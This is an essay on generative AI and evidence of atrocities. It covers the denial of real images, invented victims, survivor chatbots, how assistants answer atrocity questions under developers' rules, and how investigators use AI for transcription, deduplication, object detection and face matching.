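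1. Generative AI lets almost anyone make a convincing picture of an atrocity, and the public knows this.
2. Anyone can therefore call a genuine picture or witness fake and sound plausible without offering evidence.
3. Verification takes time, especially where governments cut internet access or arrest people for filming.
4. Meanwhile, people form a view of what happened, and a later correction does not fully change it.
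5. Every side can exploit this, so the doubt spreads to all evidence, whoever it incriminates.
6. Genuine evidence therefore loses force, and victims have to prove that their suffering is real.

Evidence from Iran strongly supports the third step. During the government's crackdown on protesters in January 2026, people sent WITNESS photographs of blood on a pavement in Shiraz. The pictures showed only the ground, because anyone who raised a phone higher risked being noticed. A woman in Tehran watched crews wash protesters' blood off the streets near her home and was too afraid to take a picture. Such fragments are hard to verify, even when the person who supplies them is honest.

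There is also good evidence for the fifth step. Iran's government has long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication, but after the Minab strike the government's opponents called the genuine photograph of the graves AI-generated. Social media users said a video of people cheering at an aid site in Gaza was synthetic. The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, backed by the US and Israel, had made the video to promote its work, and the forensics expert Hany Farid found no sign of AI in it. Alimardani and Rigot accept that the footage was genuine but argue that it was deceptive, because the foundation used it to suggest that Palestinians welcomed an operation at which people were dying.

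The fourth step is the weakest. Alimardani and Rigot support it with cases rather than measurements, and Schiff and colleagues found that a fact check could cancel the benefit of a false claim. But their participants saw the correction within the same survey, whereas a real one may take days and may never reach the people who saw the accusation. In one of Alimardani and Rigot's cases, from April 2026, the pro-Israel commentator Eyal Yakoby posted an AI-generated picture of blood-soaked streets in Tehran as if it showed the January killings. Fact-checkers exposed it. Alimardani and Rigot argue that the fake helped Iran's government cast doubt on real evidence, but they give no example of officials using it.

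### Denial before AI, and what AI adds

People denied atrocities long before AI existed. In 1995 Ratko Mladić offered an innocent explanation for photographs of Srebrenica's graves. In 2000 a cameraman for the broadcaster France 2 filmed a Palestinian boy, Muhammad al-Durrah, under fire in Gaza, and people have claimed ever since that the footage was staged. Misbar (2025), an Arab fact-checking site, describes claims that wounded Palestinians were laughing and that the boy moved his hand after his death. In 2025 people used an AI-generated image to help revive the same accusation of staging.

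Alimardani and Rigot concede that denial is old but argue that AI has made it available to everyone. During the war in Tigray from 2020 to 2022, the Ethiopian government cut communications, probably to hide atrocities. Only a state can do that, but anyone with a social media account can post "this is AI". However, one of their examples suggests that they sometimes blame AI too much. In June 2025 some Iranians did not believe that Israeli strikes were killing civilians, and Alimardani and Rigot trace this disbelief to decades of lies by Iran's government. AI-generated emergency alerts made the confusion worse, but people already had reason to distrust official warnings.

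ISD's analysis is the best evidence of how often people accuse material of being AI-generated. It covered 1,200 posts from late 2023 and late 2024 that mentioned both Gaza and AI. About a quarter claimed that all or most material from one side was synthetic. In the October 2023 sample, 62% of the posts about a specific authentic picture or video wrongly called it AI-generated. False accusations were out of proportion to the amount of deceptive AI material in the sample. Because the sample included only posts that mentioned AI, these percentages do not show how common the accusation is among all posts about the war.

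AI also makes it easy to produce images that are meant to look fake or staged, whereas a denier in 2000 had to find something suspicious in real footage. In April 2024 someone used AI to add a third leg to a photograph of an injured man at Gaza's Al Shifa Hospital. The altered picture circulated as proof that images of Palestinian victims were synthetic, even after an investigator, Tal Hagin, found the original. Lead Stories (2025) examined a synthetic picture of women and children apparently crying on demand for a cameraman, which an X user had posted as evidence that Palestinians play the victim.

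The kind of doubt that Ismail faced is also new. Deniers used to accuse witnesses of lying or acting, which conceded that the witnesses existed. A witness accused of lying can respond with evidence about the event, but one accused of being software has to prove that they exist first, and a photograph or video no longer convinces everyone.

### The wrong done to a disbelieved witness

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Her main example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, who tells the truth to a white jury that will not believe him. Robinson is imprisoned and later killed, but Fricker argues that the jury also wrongs him as a knower. The jurors treat him as if he lacked the ability to know things and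 tell others about them, which is part of what makes someone a person.

The blanket is a hard case for this definition because people can disbelieve someone unfairly without being prejudiced. Fricker allows for innocent mistakes, such as those of a hearer who had misleading evidence. Ismail's main accuser seems to have reasoned badly about AI and may have had no prejudice against Palestinians. If so, Ismail suffered harm, including the risk of losing money for food, but not testimonial injustice in Fricker's central sense.

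Other accusations fit her definition well. ISD quotes a user who responded to authentic footage of casualties in a refugee camp by writing that Palestinians "are pretending to be massacred". The user pointed to no flaw in the video and doubted it only because of who the victims were. The critics of the al-Durrah footage distrusted it partly because a Palestinian had filmed it while France 2's correspondent was elsewhere. It is fair to ask where a cameraman stood and whether other footage exists, but his nationality does not make his footage false.

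Ismail told Gizmodo that many people saw his accuser as trustworthy, while he himself did not have "the same following or credibility". The accuser could make the charge anonymously and in a few words, but Ismail had to show strangers his identity papers and his room. Shah said that people in Gaza have lost almost everything except their identities, and that to call them fake is to attack even those.

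A duty to avoid this wrong requires that doubt respond to evidence, not that anyone believe every account. Investigators at Srebrenica compared survivors' statements with the sites, and Fricker's argument gives no reason to stop doing so. But a hearer who keeps raising the standard after the witness has met it is no longer checking the account against evidence.

### Recorded answers and generated ones

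Museums and developers face a different problem when witnesses can no longer speak. The Claims Conference, which negotiates compensation for Holocaust survivors, projected in 2025 that about 70% of living Jewish survivors would die within ten years. Students who have questioned a survivor often remember the meeting for years, and reading a book does not let them ask questions.

The USC Shoah Foundation, an archive of survivors' testimony, runs a project called Dimensions in Testimony. Survivors spend several days in a studio recording answers to questions, often a thousand or more. When a museum visitor asks something, software transcribes the question and plays the recorded answer that seems to match best. Pinchas Gutter, who survived Majdanek, was the first to take part. He agreed to the project and gave every answer himself, and the software only chooses among them.

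The software can still choose the wrong recording. If a visitor asks whether Gutter forgives the guards and it plays a "no" that he gave to another question, the exchange is false even though he spoke every word. The format also limits the witness to what the interviewers thought to ask. A living survivor could object to the question or reconsider the answer.

A generative chatbot removes that limit by writing new answers in the person's voice. This appeals to teachers because pupils can ask anything, in any language, and get a reply. But the witness never spoke those words and cannot correct them. In January 2025 the German historian Henrik Schönemann tested a chatbot from the company SchoolAI that spoke as Anne Frank. When he asked who was responsible for her death, its answer blamed no one and turned to learning from the past. Such an answer sanitises the history while carrying the authority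 of one of its victims.

The argument for chatbots that speak as perpetrators is that pupils who question them might learn how such people justified themselves. But real perpetrators lied to protect themselves, and a model that imitates them may repeat those lies or invent new ones, as did the simulated Joseph Goebbels that UNESCO warned about in 2024. Goebbels's diaries and speeches would teach pupils more about his excuses, and a teacher can point out the falsehoods in them.

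Atay Kozlovski and Mykola Makhortykh examine how far such simulations of survivors could be acceptable in *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025). They apply a principle that the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm developed for digital duplicates, meaning software that imitates a particular person. A duplicate is permissible if it meets five conditions:

- The person has consented to its creation and use.
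- It has at least some positive value.
- People who interact with it know what it is.
- Its makers have taken suitable steps to reduce the risk of harm.
- The situation does not require the real person's presence.

Kozlovski and Makhortykh see possible benefits for education and propose safeguards against harm to survivors, users and developers. Requiring consent already rules out many simulations. Anne Frank never agreed to become a chatbot, and a survivor who recorded an interview in 1995 could not have foreseen one. The purpose of the simulation matters most. Software that explains how a ghetto worked does not need to speak as a particular person, so it does not need a survivor's face. If the purpose is to testify, the person who was there has to vouch for the words, because no safeguard can replace a witness's own commitment to them.

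### Invented victims

Some images show victims who never existed. In 2025 a Facebook post showed a curly-haired girl on a tricycle and named her as Hannelore Kaufmann, a 13-year-old from Berlin who had died at Auschwitz. There was no such victim, and AI had generated the picture. The BBC traced many similar posts to spammers who earned money from the attention the posts attracted.

People also make these images out of sympathy. Many victims left no photograph, and a face can move readers when a number does not. But people could instead share the real names and photographs that the Auschwitz Museum has. The museum objects that fictional victims disrespect the people who died there, and Holocaust organisations told the BBC that the images also distress survivors and their families. A relative searching for traces of a murdered aunt should not have to work out whether a girl in a picture ever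 existed.

This also happens in current wars. DW's *Fact check* describes a synthetic picture of two boys in identical pyjamas under a turquoise blanket in a muddy tent in Gaza. Millions of people saw it, often with no clear label. Thousands of children there really were living in flooded tents. When Storm Byron hit Gaza in December 2025, a video of five soaked children spread widely. Misbar (2025) identified it as AI-generated and found that such videos had fed denial of the real disaster. People who share fake images of children to draw attention to real ones give sceptics an example of fakery to cite.

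Labels on AI-generated images help less than intended. ISD warns that later users may repost the images without them. In ISD's sample, the share of posts with openly AI-generated images rose from 5% in October 2023 to 14.8% in September 2024. One user objected to such images because "there are enough real images of the events".

Image generators do not check whether the events they depict took place. Makhortykh and Bareikytė (2025), in *Generic visuality of war?*, asked two generators for a "professional photo" of each of 41 Ukrainian cities under attack, occupied or liberated. Midjourney, an American model, produced a picture for every request, including those for Kyiv under Russian occupation and cities under NATO occupation, neither of which ever happened. Kandinsky, from a Russian state-owned bank, blocked 49% of the requests, even after the researchers had dropped prompts with Ukraine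 as the attacker because it rejected the word "Ukraine". The pictures date from March 2024, so current versions may behave differently.

### Synthetic pictures for a cause

Human rights organisations have a reason to use synthetic images, because a real photograph can endanger its subject. In 2023 Amnesty International's Norwegian branch posted AI-generated pictures to mark two years since Colombian police violently suppressed mass protests. One showed officers dragging away a woman wrapped in the national flag. Amnesty said it wanted to protect protesters from reprisals, and the pictures carried a small notice that AI had made them.

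Photographers and others objected, and Amnesty withdrew the images, saying it did not want the criticism to distract from the victims. The flag's stripes were in the wrong order and the police uniforms were out of date. A flawless picture would have been worse, because Amnesty depends on people believing its evidence, and governments it accuses already say it makes things up. Photojournalists had taken risks to record the real protests. Amnesty could have used their pictures with the faces hidden, or commissioned drawings, which nobody mistakes for evidence.

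The case for synthetic pictures is stronger where no photographs exist. In 2023 the Australian law firm Maurice Blackburn published AI-generated scenes from offshore detention centres, which journalists had rarely been able to enter, based on statements by refugees who had lived there. The refugees can vouch for their statements, but an image generator still has to add details that no statement contains, such as the expression on a guard's face.

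An AI-generated image that spells out a slogan raises fewer difficulties than one that only depicts a scene. Michigan Public (2024) reports that a Malaysian user known as AbKa made a picture of a vast tent camp in which white tents spelled out "All eyes on Rafah", a phrase that a World Health Organization official had made famous. Nobody could mistake it for a photograph of Rafah, and AbKa added two watermarks, one naming her and one stating that AI had made the picture. A very similar image without those watermarks later reached tens of millions of people on Instagram. It drew attention to Rafah, but its neat rows of tents did not show what was happening there.

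### Tracing every sentence

A simple test separates testimony from imitation: can the user trace every sentence to something the person said?

| Format | Can the user trace the words? | What it can honestly claim to be |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded interview with question matching | Yes, if the screen also shows the question the survivor originally answered | Testimony |
| Chatbot that quotes an archive and links each quotation | Yes | A guide to testimony |
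| Chatbot that writes new answers as a real person | No | Fiction |
| Picture of an invented victim | No, because nobody said anything | Fiction |
| Synthetic picture based on a witness's statement | The statement can be traced, but not all the visual details | Illustration |

The original question is needed to prevent the false "no" about forgiveness. Translations are acceptable as long as the user can reach the recording in its original language. Tracing alone is not enough because an editor can join true sentences in a misleading way, so the link should lead to the whole interview, not just the extract.

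The test allows novels and films about atrocities, which invent dialogue but still teach people a great deal. A novelist publishes under their own name and answers for the invention, and readers know that the characters' words are not evidence. A chatbot that says "I remember the train" under a survivor's name and photograph gives no such signal, and any notice at the start of the conversation is lost when someone shares a screenshot of the answer.

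Developers could keep much of the convenience of a chatbot while answering only with recorded testimony. A model could interpret a pupil's question, search thousands of recorded interviews and play the relevant passages, including ones where survivors disagree. If no survivor had discussed the subject, the screen would show a notice that there was no recorded answer.

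## How an assistant should answer questions about atrocities

For most questions about an atrocity, an assistant should give the established account, name who established it, and link to the evidence. Other questions call for refusing, rebutting denial, or presenting all sides, and many bad answers come from choosing the wrong approach.

### Four ways to answer

If an assistant finds no reliable death toll for a village massacre, it should tell the user so and give the rest of what it found. The best argument for refusing to answer is that an assistant that stays silent cannot spread a falsehood. This argument is strongest for atrocities that few people have written about, because models tend to invent details about them.

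Refusing to discuss a whole subject is hard to defend. Committed deniers have plenty of websites to turn to, so the refusal mostly affects students writing essays, survivors' relatives looking for the name of a camp, and researchers who study denial. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules, described refusing a polarising topic as "itself a form of agenda" that favours the prevailing account. In one example, about Tiananmen Square, a model broke the rule if it refused to answer or if it described the square's monuments and parades but left out the massacre.

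Rebutting denial works best when the user has already come across the false claim. Someone who asks whether the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection needs to hear about the staircase and the peephole, and the experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that specific evidence of this kind can change minds. But a twelve-year-old who asks how many people died at Auschwitz does not need to hear about Fred Leuchter's claims. An assistant that added a rebuttal to every answer would spread denial claims to users who had never heard them.

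Giving the established account with sources serves the most users and lets them check it. An assistant can also find evidence that users would not have found alone. Mike Caulfield, the digital literacy expert, told Huo that in some cases the only debunk of a conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and AI tools found and summarised it for him. The weakness of this policy is that an established account can be wrong, as the figure of four million dead at Auschwitz was. Including a date and a link limits the damage, because the reader can see how old the account is and what it is based on.

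Presenting all sides is right when the evidence leaves a question open, as with Stalin's intent in the Holodomor. It also limits the developer's influence, since a company should not settle open questions for the hundreds of millions of people who use its product. OpenAI gave a similar reason in its 2025 rules, writing that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". The danger is false balance, which Kryshtal got from several models just by asking them to be neutral.

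An assistant may need to handle parts of the same answer differently, because what happened, what a court found and what to call the event can be settled to different degrees. If asked about the Hutu refugees in Zaire, for example, it should state plainly that Rwandan and rebel forces killed large numbers of them, report that no court has ruled on whether this was genocide, and present both sides on whether the killings meet the definition.

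### What developers' rules require

OpenAI has since replaced its 2025 rules with a new version, which it announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the new version's five core values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old.

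Under the 2025 version, a model should emphasise the positions with "the strongest scientific support" on factual questions, and OpenAI was still quoting that line to NPR in the summer of 2026. Where no valid opposing view exists, the model should answer directly, without "false neutrality". Where there are several views, it should give them attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". However, a widely accepted view can contradict the evidence. Many people in Serbia do not accept that the killings at Srebrenica were genocide, but their number is not evidence about what happened there. An assistant should answer questions of fact from the evidence and report the level of acceptance separately, as public opinion.

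Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The older Tiananmen example has the same problem, since hardly anyone outside the reach of Chinese censorship would defend leaving out the massacre. The killings in Zaire would be a more useful example.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic describes how it intends its assistant to behave, relying more on character and judgement than on fixed rules, and concedes that Claude may fall short. Fortune (2025) reported in November that Anthropic was training Claude for "political even-handedness", which includes treating competing viewpoints with "equal depth". That is sensible for an argument about taxes, but it would produce false balance if applied to the question of whether soldiers shot the prisoners at Kravica. The January 2026 constitution guards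 against this by reserving such even-handedness for questions on which informed people disagree.

In July 2025, xAI's published instructions told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and to look for sources representing all parties to a subjective claim. The second instruction is reasonable for an unresolved dispute. xAI revises these instructions often, so the 2025 wording is a poor guide to how Grok behaves now.

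Published rules may not cover every product that uses a model. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI gives outside developers broad freedom to set the model's point of view and acknowledges that users may not know about it. It calls for more protection against bias and omissions in ChatGPT. A museum guide or homework app that runs on the same model could therefore give a one-sided history that ChatGPT would not.

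### Moral commentary

An assistant that moralises about some massacres and not others, as the chatbots of 2023 did, implies a ranking of them. Makhortykh and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes used moral remarks to stress that most Ukrainians had not taken part in Nazi crimes, while Bard occasionally used them to stress how unacceptable collaboration was. Both points may be fair, but each alone would give readers a different idea of who was responsible. When ChatGPT warned in one answer against blaming a whole nation for the actions of "a few collaborators", it was also making a factual claim about how many people collaborated.

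The researchers suggest a common standard for moral framing. Adding the same sentence to every atrocity would avoid ranking them, but they note that stock phrases also flatten the differences between events and usually follow conventions from the Global North. A simpler rule is to leave out moral commentary unless the user asks for it. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a model should clearly say that genocide is wrong if asked whether it is justified, but on sensitive subjects generally it should avoid subjective terms unless it is quoting someone or citing a source.

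People whose relatives died in a massacre may find a flat tone indifferent. An assistant can mostly avoid this by describing exactly what happened. "Soldiers tied the prisoners' hands and shot them" does not need an adjective. The assistant can also quote survivors and link to the recordings, because their words have an authority that a model's expression of sorrow lacks.

### When national law conflicts with the record

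Memory laws restrict what people may state about the past. One French memory law, which prosecutors are using in the case over Grok's Auschwitz post, forbids denying certain crimes that courts have established. An accurate assistant can easily obey it. Even so, a group of French historians, including Pierre Nora and Pierre Vidal-Naquet, called in 2005 for the repeal of this and other memory laws because they did not think parliament should define historical truth.

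Russia's 2014 law also bans denial of facts that the Nuremberg tribunal established, but it extends to knowingly false statements about what the Soviet Union did in the Second World War. In 2016 a court in Perm fined Vladimir Luzgin, a mechanic, for sharing a text stating that the Soviet Union and Germany had jointly attacked Poland in 1939. Both countries did invade Poland that September. A 2022 law against "false information" about the armed forces covers current events. A Moscow court used it to sentence the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years in prison for talking about the killings of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine.

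Rwanda is the hardest of the three cases, because its law protects the memory of a real genocide from people who deny it. But the 2018 version also makes it a crime to state that the genocide of the Tutsi was not planned, so an assistant that carelessly explained Théoneste Bagosora's acquittal of conspiracy might break the law. Rwandan courts jailed the opposition politician Victoire Ingabire, partly over a 2010 speech in which she asked why a genocide memorial did not also commemorate Hutu victims. In 2017 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled that Rwanda had violated her freedom of expression.

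An assistant that deferred to the law of each user's country would give accurate answers about Bucha in Paris and the Russian government's version in Moscow. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* states that the company's rules apply everywhere it deploys its models and promises openness about local changes. But the 2025 Model Spec's limits on what local versions may change include an exception for legal compliance, which would cover memory laws. That exception is in the "red-line principles", which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged in the new version.

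A developer can sometimes justify withholding an answer to obey a law, but can't justify giving a false one. If Russian law prevented an assistant from describing the killings in Bucha, the assistant should tell the user that a legal restriction applied. This would still let a government remove a massacre from the assistant's answers, so one could argue that the company should leave the country instead. Leaving would also deprive people there of accurate answers on every subject the law does not cover, though the case for leaving gets stronger as the law covers more history.

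### A leading question about a strike

Suppose a user asks, "Why did Iran bomb its own school in Minab?" The question takes for granted who carried out the strike of 28 February 2026. An assistant that responds by listing possible Iranian motives has accepted a premise that the evidence contradicts. The following answer is poor in a less obvious way:

> American and Iranian officials have given very different accounts of the Minab school strike, and President Trump has suggested that some images may be AI-generated. Because of the war, we may never know the full truth.

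Each sentence is defensible, but together they suggest that the evidence is evenly divided. The answer also omits the investigation that found American forces likely responsible.

A better answer would first correct the premise: "The published evidence points to an American strike, not an Iranian one." It would then distinguish what the user can rely on from what is still unresolved.

| Part of the answer | What it should tell the user | Where it should link |
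|---|---|---|
| Established | Munitions hit a primary school in Minab on 28 February 2026. Workers dug rows of graves in the town's cemetery over the next few days. | Human Rights Watch's analysis and satellite images |
| Who found what | Reuters reported that an initial US military investigation found American forces likely responsible. Forensic Architecture identified the outline of a Tomahawk missile in videos of a second wave of strikes. | The Reuters report and the videos |
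| Disputed | Trump suggested in July that images from the school might be AI-generated, but offered no evidence. | The full transcript of his interview |
| Unknown | The exact death toll, which Iranian state media put at 168, and whether old intelligence or another mistake led to the strike. | The state media figure, labelled as such |

The answer should also mention that Reuters was describing findings the Pentagon had not acknowledged. A news report about an investigation is weaker evidence than the investigation itself, and the user should know which one the answer links to. The answer should include the date, because a published Pentagon report could change what the answer should say.

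The correction has to come first, because many users may never reach a late caveat like Meta AI's in the NPR test. Naming the source of a claim can also be enough to make a reader cautious. When the testers asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than audited data.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in August 2026 the company clarified how its models should handle "false or unsupported premises". An assistant should respond differently to a false premise than to an unsupported one. If nobody had investigated the Minab strike, for example, the assistant should say that no one had shown who bombed the school, but it should not claim that Iran wasn't responsible.

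### A denialist speech for a history lesson

Suppose a teacher asks an assistant to write a speech denying the Srebrenica genocide so that a class can refute it. Refusing does not help the class and may send the teacher to a denier's website. Writing a complete, polished speech with a warning at the top is also a poor answer, because anyone can copy the speech without the warning.

OpenAI's 2025 rules come close to allowing the second answer. In one example, a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, and the model should provide it but acknowledge in its first sentence that his regime caused millions of deaths. But calling someone a good leader is a judgement that people can defend, however badly, without misstating facts, while a speech denying the Srebrenica massacre would have to misstate them.

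A better answer would give the class the claims such a speech would make, each with the evidence against it.

| Claim in the speech | How it misleads | Evidence for the class |
|---|---|---|
| "The dead were soldiers who fell in combat." | It stretches a small concession. The judges accepted only that some of the bodies might be those of men killed in fighting. | Investigators recovered 448 blindfolds and 423 ligatures. |
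| "Investigators found only 2,028 bodies." | It presents an early minimum count as the final total. | ICMP had identified 7,023 of the missing by June 2026. |
| "Untrained radio operators made up the intercepts." | It attacks one source as though no other evidence supported it. | A Bosnian Serb brigade's own records match an intercepted request for 500 litres of diesel. |

The assistant cannot check that the user is a teacher, but this answer is suitable for almost anyone. A propagandist who deleted the second and third columns would be left with three bare claims that are already easy to find online.

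A teacher might argue that pupils need to feel the pull of a skilful speech denying an atrocity before they can learn to resist it. A real denial serves that purpose better than an invented one, because the class can find out who made it, when, and what they stood to gain. The judgment in David Irving's libel case sets out his arguments next to the evidence against them, and the Srebrenica Memorial Center's annual reports collect recent examples of denial from the media. A playwright has a stronger reason to ask for a continuous speech, because a character may need to deny the crime on stage. An assistant could write it as a scene in which another character answers.

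### What institutions have asked for, and what works

In its 2024 report on AI and the Holocaust, UNESCO asked developers to work with historians, educators, survivors and their descendants when they design new tools. It also asked companies to follow its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which covers fairness, transparency and human rights. IHRA notes that in February 2024 eight technology companies became the first to sign a commitment to develop AI ethically. Microsoft was the only one of the eight with a widely used consumer assistant. The commitment is also too general to help anyone judge a particular answer about the Holocaust.

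UNESCO has complained that 60 to 80% of the top image results for the Holocaust on search engines show a single site, Auschwitz-Birkenau. An assistant that always chose its examples from there could likewise leave users with the impression that the Holocaust happened in one place, even if it got every fact right. This is difficult to fix by correcting individual answers, so developers would have to check which events the assistant chooses across many answers.

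Museums and memorials have been more concerned with pictures. The Auschwitz Museum has objected to invented victims, and in January 2026 German memorial sites asked social media companies to act against synthetic Holocaust images. Those requests are mainly for platforms and do not cover how a developer's assistant should answer questions. Makhortykh and colleagues argue that people need to agree on what good AI behaviour in this field would look like before anyone can write a standard for it.

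Developers have mostly responded with general measures, such as web search, links and published rules. In September 2025, OpenAI also replaced its guidance on refusals with "safe completion", in which a model gives as much help as it safely can. The company expected this to make answers more helpful and transparent, but that expectation is not evidence that answers improved.

Writing a rule does not ensure that a model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own rules, with the developers' models as judges, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. The test was not about atrocities, and newer models may do better, but OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect its rules.

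There is better evidence for publishing reliable pages, since chatbots corrected their errors after Full Fact's fact checks appeared. Evidence is missing on how written rules affect answers about atrocities. Kryshtal, Ortu and colleagues, and Ulloa and colleagues all compared different models, but none tested one model with and without a particular rule. A developer could do this with little effort by asking both versions the same questions in several languages and publishing all the answers.

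## What investigators use AI for

Investigators use AI mainly to find the few items that deserve a close look in collections too large for any team to review. Software transcribes recordings, groups duplicate records, searches video for weapons and compares faces. An investigator who opens an item that the software wrongly brought up can see the mistake, but usually nobody finds out when the software misses something important.

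### More material than anyone can read

The UN General Assembly set up the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM) in 2016 to collect evidence of crimes in Syria. In 2019 IIIM reported that it held about a million records and more than 24 terabytes of data. IIIM (2024) reports an archive of about 246 terabytes, ten times as much, and 344 requests for help from 16 jurisdictions.

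A similar UN body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), collects evidence of crimes there. By mid-2026 it had processed more than 28 million items from over 1,600 sources. At ten seconds an item, one person working 40 hours a week would need more than 37 years to look at everything once. In Ukraine, prosecutors had registered more than 150,000 suspected war crimes by early 2025.

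In May 2023, the prosecutor's office at the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague opened OTPLink, an online portal where anyone can submit material. Most of what arrives is not evidence. *OTP Annual Report 2023* (ICC Office of the Prosecutor, 2023) shows how staff had classified the first 10,528 submissions by early October.

| Classification | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General communication | 9,687 | 92.0% |
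| Needs further review | 693 | 6.6% |
| Evidence relevant to a situation | 99 | 0.9% |
| Formal communication under article 15, which can prompt an investigation | 48 | 0.5% |

Software trained to recognise the 99 and set the rest aside could miss messages that prove nothing today but matter once investigators have a suspect. In all, 3,959 submissions concerned a situation that the office was already examining, and more than 3,100 of the "general communications" must be among them.

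### Transcribing and translating

Speech recognition software turns a recording into text that investigators can search. The ICC prosecutor's office included automatic transcription and translation in Project Harmony, the overhaul of its evidence systems that began in 2022. In its 2023 report, the office predicted that analysing, transcribing and processing audio and video might take hours or minutes instead of the previous four to six weeks. The report's chapter on technology gives no error rates for these tools.

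In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on recordings of American English speakers, some of whom had a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these invented phrases were harmful, for example because they added violence. Invented phrases were more common in recordings with long pauses. The tests date from 2023, and newer versions may do better, but a phone recording from a war zone is also much harder to transcribe than an interview in a quiet room.

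An invented sentence about a shooting is especially dangerous in a murder inquiry because it looks like what the investigator hopes to find. The remedy is to have someone who speaks the language listen to the passage before anyone relies on it.

Translation software lets investigators search material in languages they cannot read. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM) is developing AI-supported tools to translate Burmese into English. Witnesses in Myanmar speak many other languages, including Rohingya, which has far less written text for a model to learn from. A tool that works well on Burmese government documents may therefore do badly on victims' accounts.

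### Grouping duplicates

Several organisations may record the same death, each with a different spelling of the victim's name. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), an American non-profit, faced this problem in 2014 when it counted documented killings in Syria for the UN human rights office. Its 318,910 records that identified a victim formed about 51 billion possible pairs.

Software first discarded pairs of records that had too little in common to be the same person. People labelled a sample of the remaining pairs as matches or non-matches, and a model learned from their decisions how much weight to give to similar names, dates and places. It then scored the other pairs, and the software grouped records that appeared to describe the same death. This left 191,369 distinct victims, 40% fewer than the number of records.

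Mistakes in this process change the death toll. If the software merges two cousins who had the same name and died on the same day, one of them is left out of the count. If it fails to recognise two spellings of one name, it counts a single victim twice. Statisticians can estimate both kinds of error by setting aside some of the labelled pairs and checking the software against them.

Similar tools group copies of a video, so that an analyst can review it once and look for the first upload. Investigators should keep every copy, because one may run a few seconds longer or still have the camera's original metadata.

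### Finding weapons and uniforms in video

An object detector learns from labelled pictures and then marks the frames in which it finds something similar. Torres Sepulveda and Yolum explain in *AI for Open Source Investigation* that this works well for cats because there are plenty of photographs to learn from, but badly for a new weapon because there may be only a handful.

VFRAME, a project by the artist and researcher Adam Harvey, makes its own training images to make up for the shortage of real ones. It builds a digital model of a munition, generates images of it in many settings and photographs 3D-printed replicas. Harvey worked with Mnemonic, a Berlin organisation that preserves footage from Syria, Yemen, Ukraine and Sudan. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2020 that Mnemonic's Yemeni archive contained 5.9 billion video frames. One person would need 2,750 days of continuous work to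 search them for a particular cluster munition, while software on an ordinary desktop computer would need about 30 days.

IIMM has built its own system, which searches more than five million photographs and videos for specific weapons and insignia. A match can show that a type of weapon was present, but not who fired it or whether the attack was a crime. The choice of training pictures also affects which crimes investigators find. IIMM investigates both Myanmar's army and the armed groups fighting it. If its detectors recognised the army's badges and not those of a small militia, the militia's crimes would be harder to find.

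### Detecting damage from space

Software can compare satellite images of the same place from different dates and mark what has changed, such as burned houses or freshly dug soil. In 2016 Amnesty International recruited more than 28,000 volunteers to look for destroyed villages in satellite images of Darfur, in western Sudan. Researchers later used the volunteers' labels to train a model to do the same task.

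In 2023, *The New York Times* trained software to look for bomb craters in southern Gaza. The software also picked out shadows and water towers, so reporters reviewed the results by hand. They identified 208 craters of a size that experts associate with 2,000-pound bombs. The newspaper warned that it had probably missed many more because satellite coverage was limited. Investigators would need other evidence to establish who died and whether the strikes were lawful.

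The ICC prosecutor's office brought its satellite, open-source and military analysts together in a new Information Fusion Centre (ICC Office of the Prosecutor, 2024). Satellite evidence is most useful in a mixed team like this. At Minab, satellite images of the cemetery showed when workers dug the graves, but only photographs from the ground showed the funerals.

### Matching faces

Face recognition software converts a face into a list of numbers and looks for similar lists in a database. Clearview AI, an American company, has a database of billions of photographs from the web. *TIME* reported in November 2023 that more than 1,500 officials in 18 Ukrainian agencies had used the company's software to identify over 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials. That figure counts the identifications users made, whether or not they were correct.

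Even a very accurate system produces wrong matches when the database is large:

expected wrong matches = N × f

Suppose face recognition software wrongly accepts one in a million comparisons between different people. Searching ten million photographs of other people for a soldier seen in a video would then return ten wrong matches on average, even if the soldier is not in the database. The people it returns look like him, so a quick human glance is a poor check. His unit, his phone records or a tattoo would be better checks because they do not depend on his face.

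### Placing a picture

Assistants often misplaced photographs in the Bellingcat and Tow Center tests, so investigators need to confirm any location an assistant suggests. Bellingcat also offers a search tool that works without a language model. An investigator who sees a school, a railway and a water tower in a video can use it to search for every place in an area where those features are close together.

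IIMM has had a specialised open-source unit since 2020. According to Swissinfo, the unit works out when and where videos were filmed, including several that showed the execution of captured prisoners, and traces each to its first appearance on social media. Finding the first post can lead to the person who filmed the video.

### Searching documents and questioning a case file

Software can extract names, dates and places from documents and arrange them in a timeline. IIMM's Case Analysis Platform organises facts from the evidence by what prosecutors must prove for each crime, for example that an attack on civilians was widespread. Since 2023, Eurojust, the EU agency that helps national prosecutors work together, has run a database of evidence on international crimes. It helps prosecutors in one country find out what evidence those in another already hold. Such searches depend on names, and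 an Arabic name may have a dozen spellings in European files.

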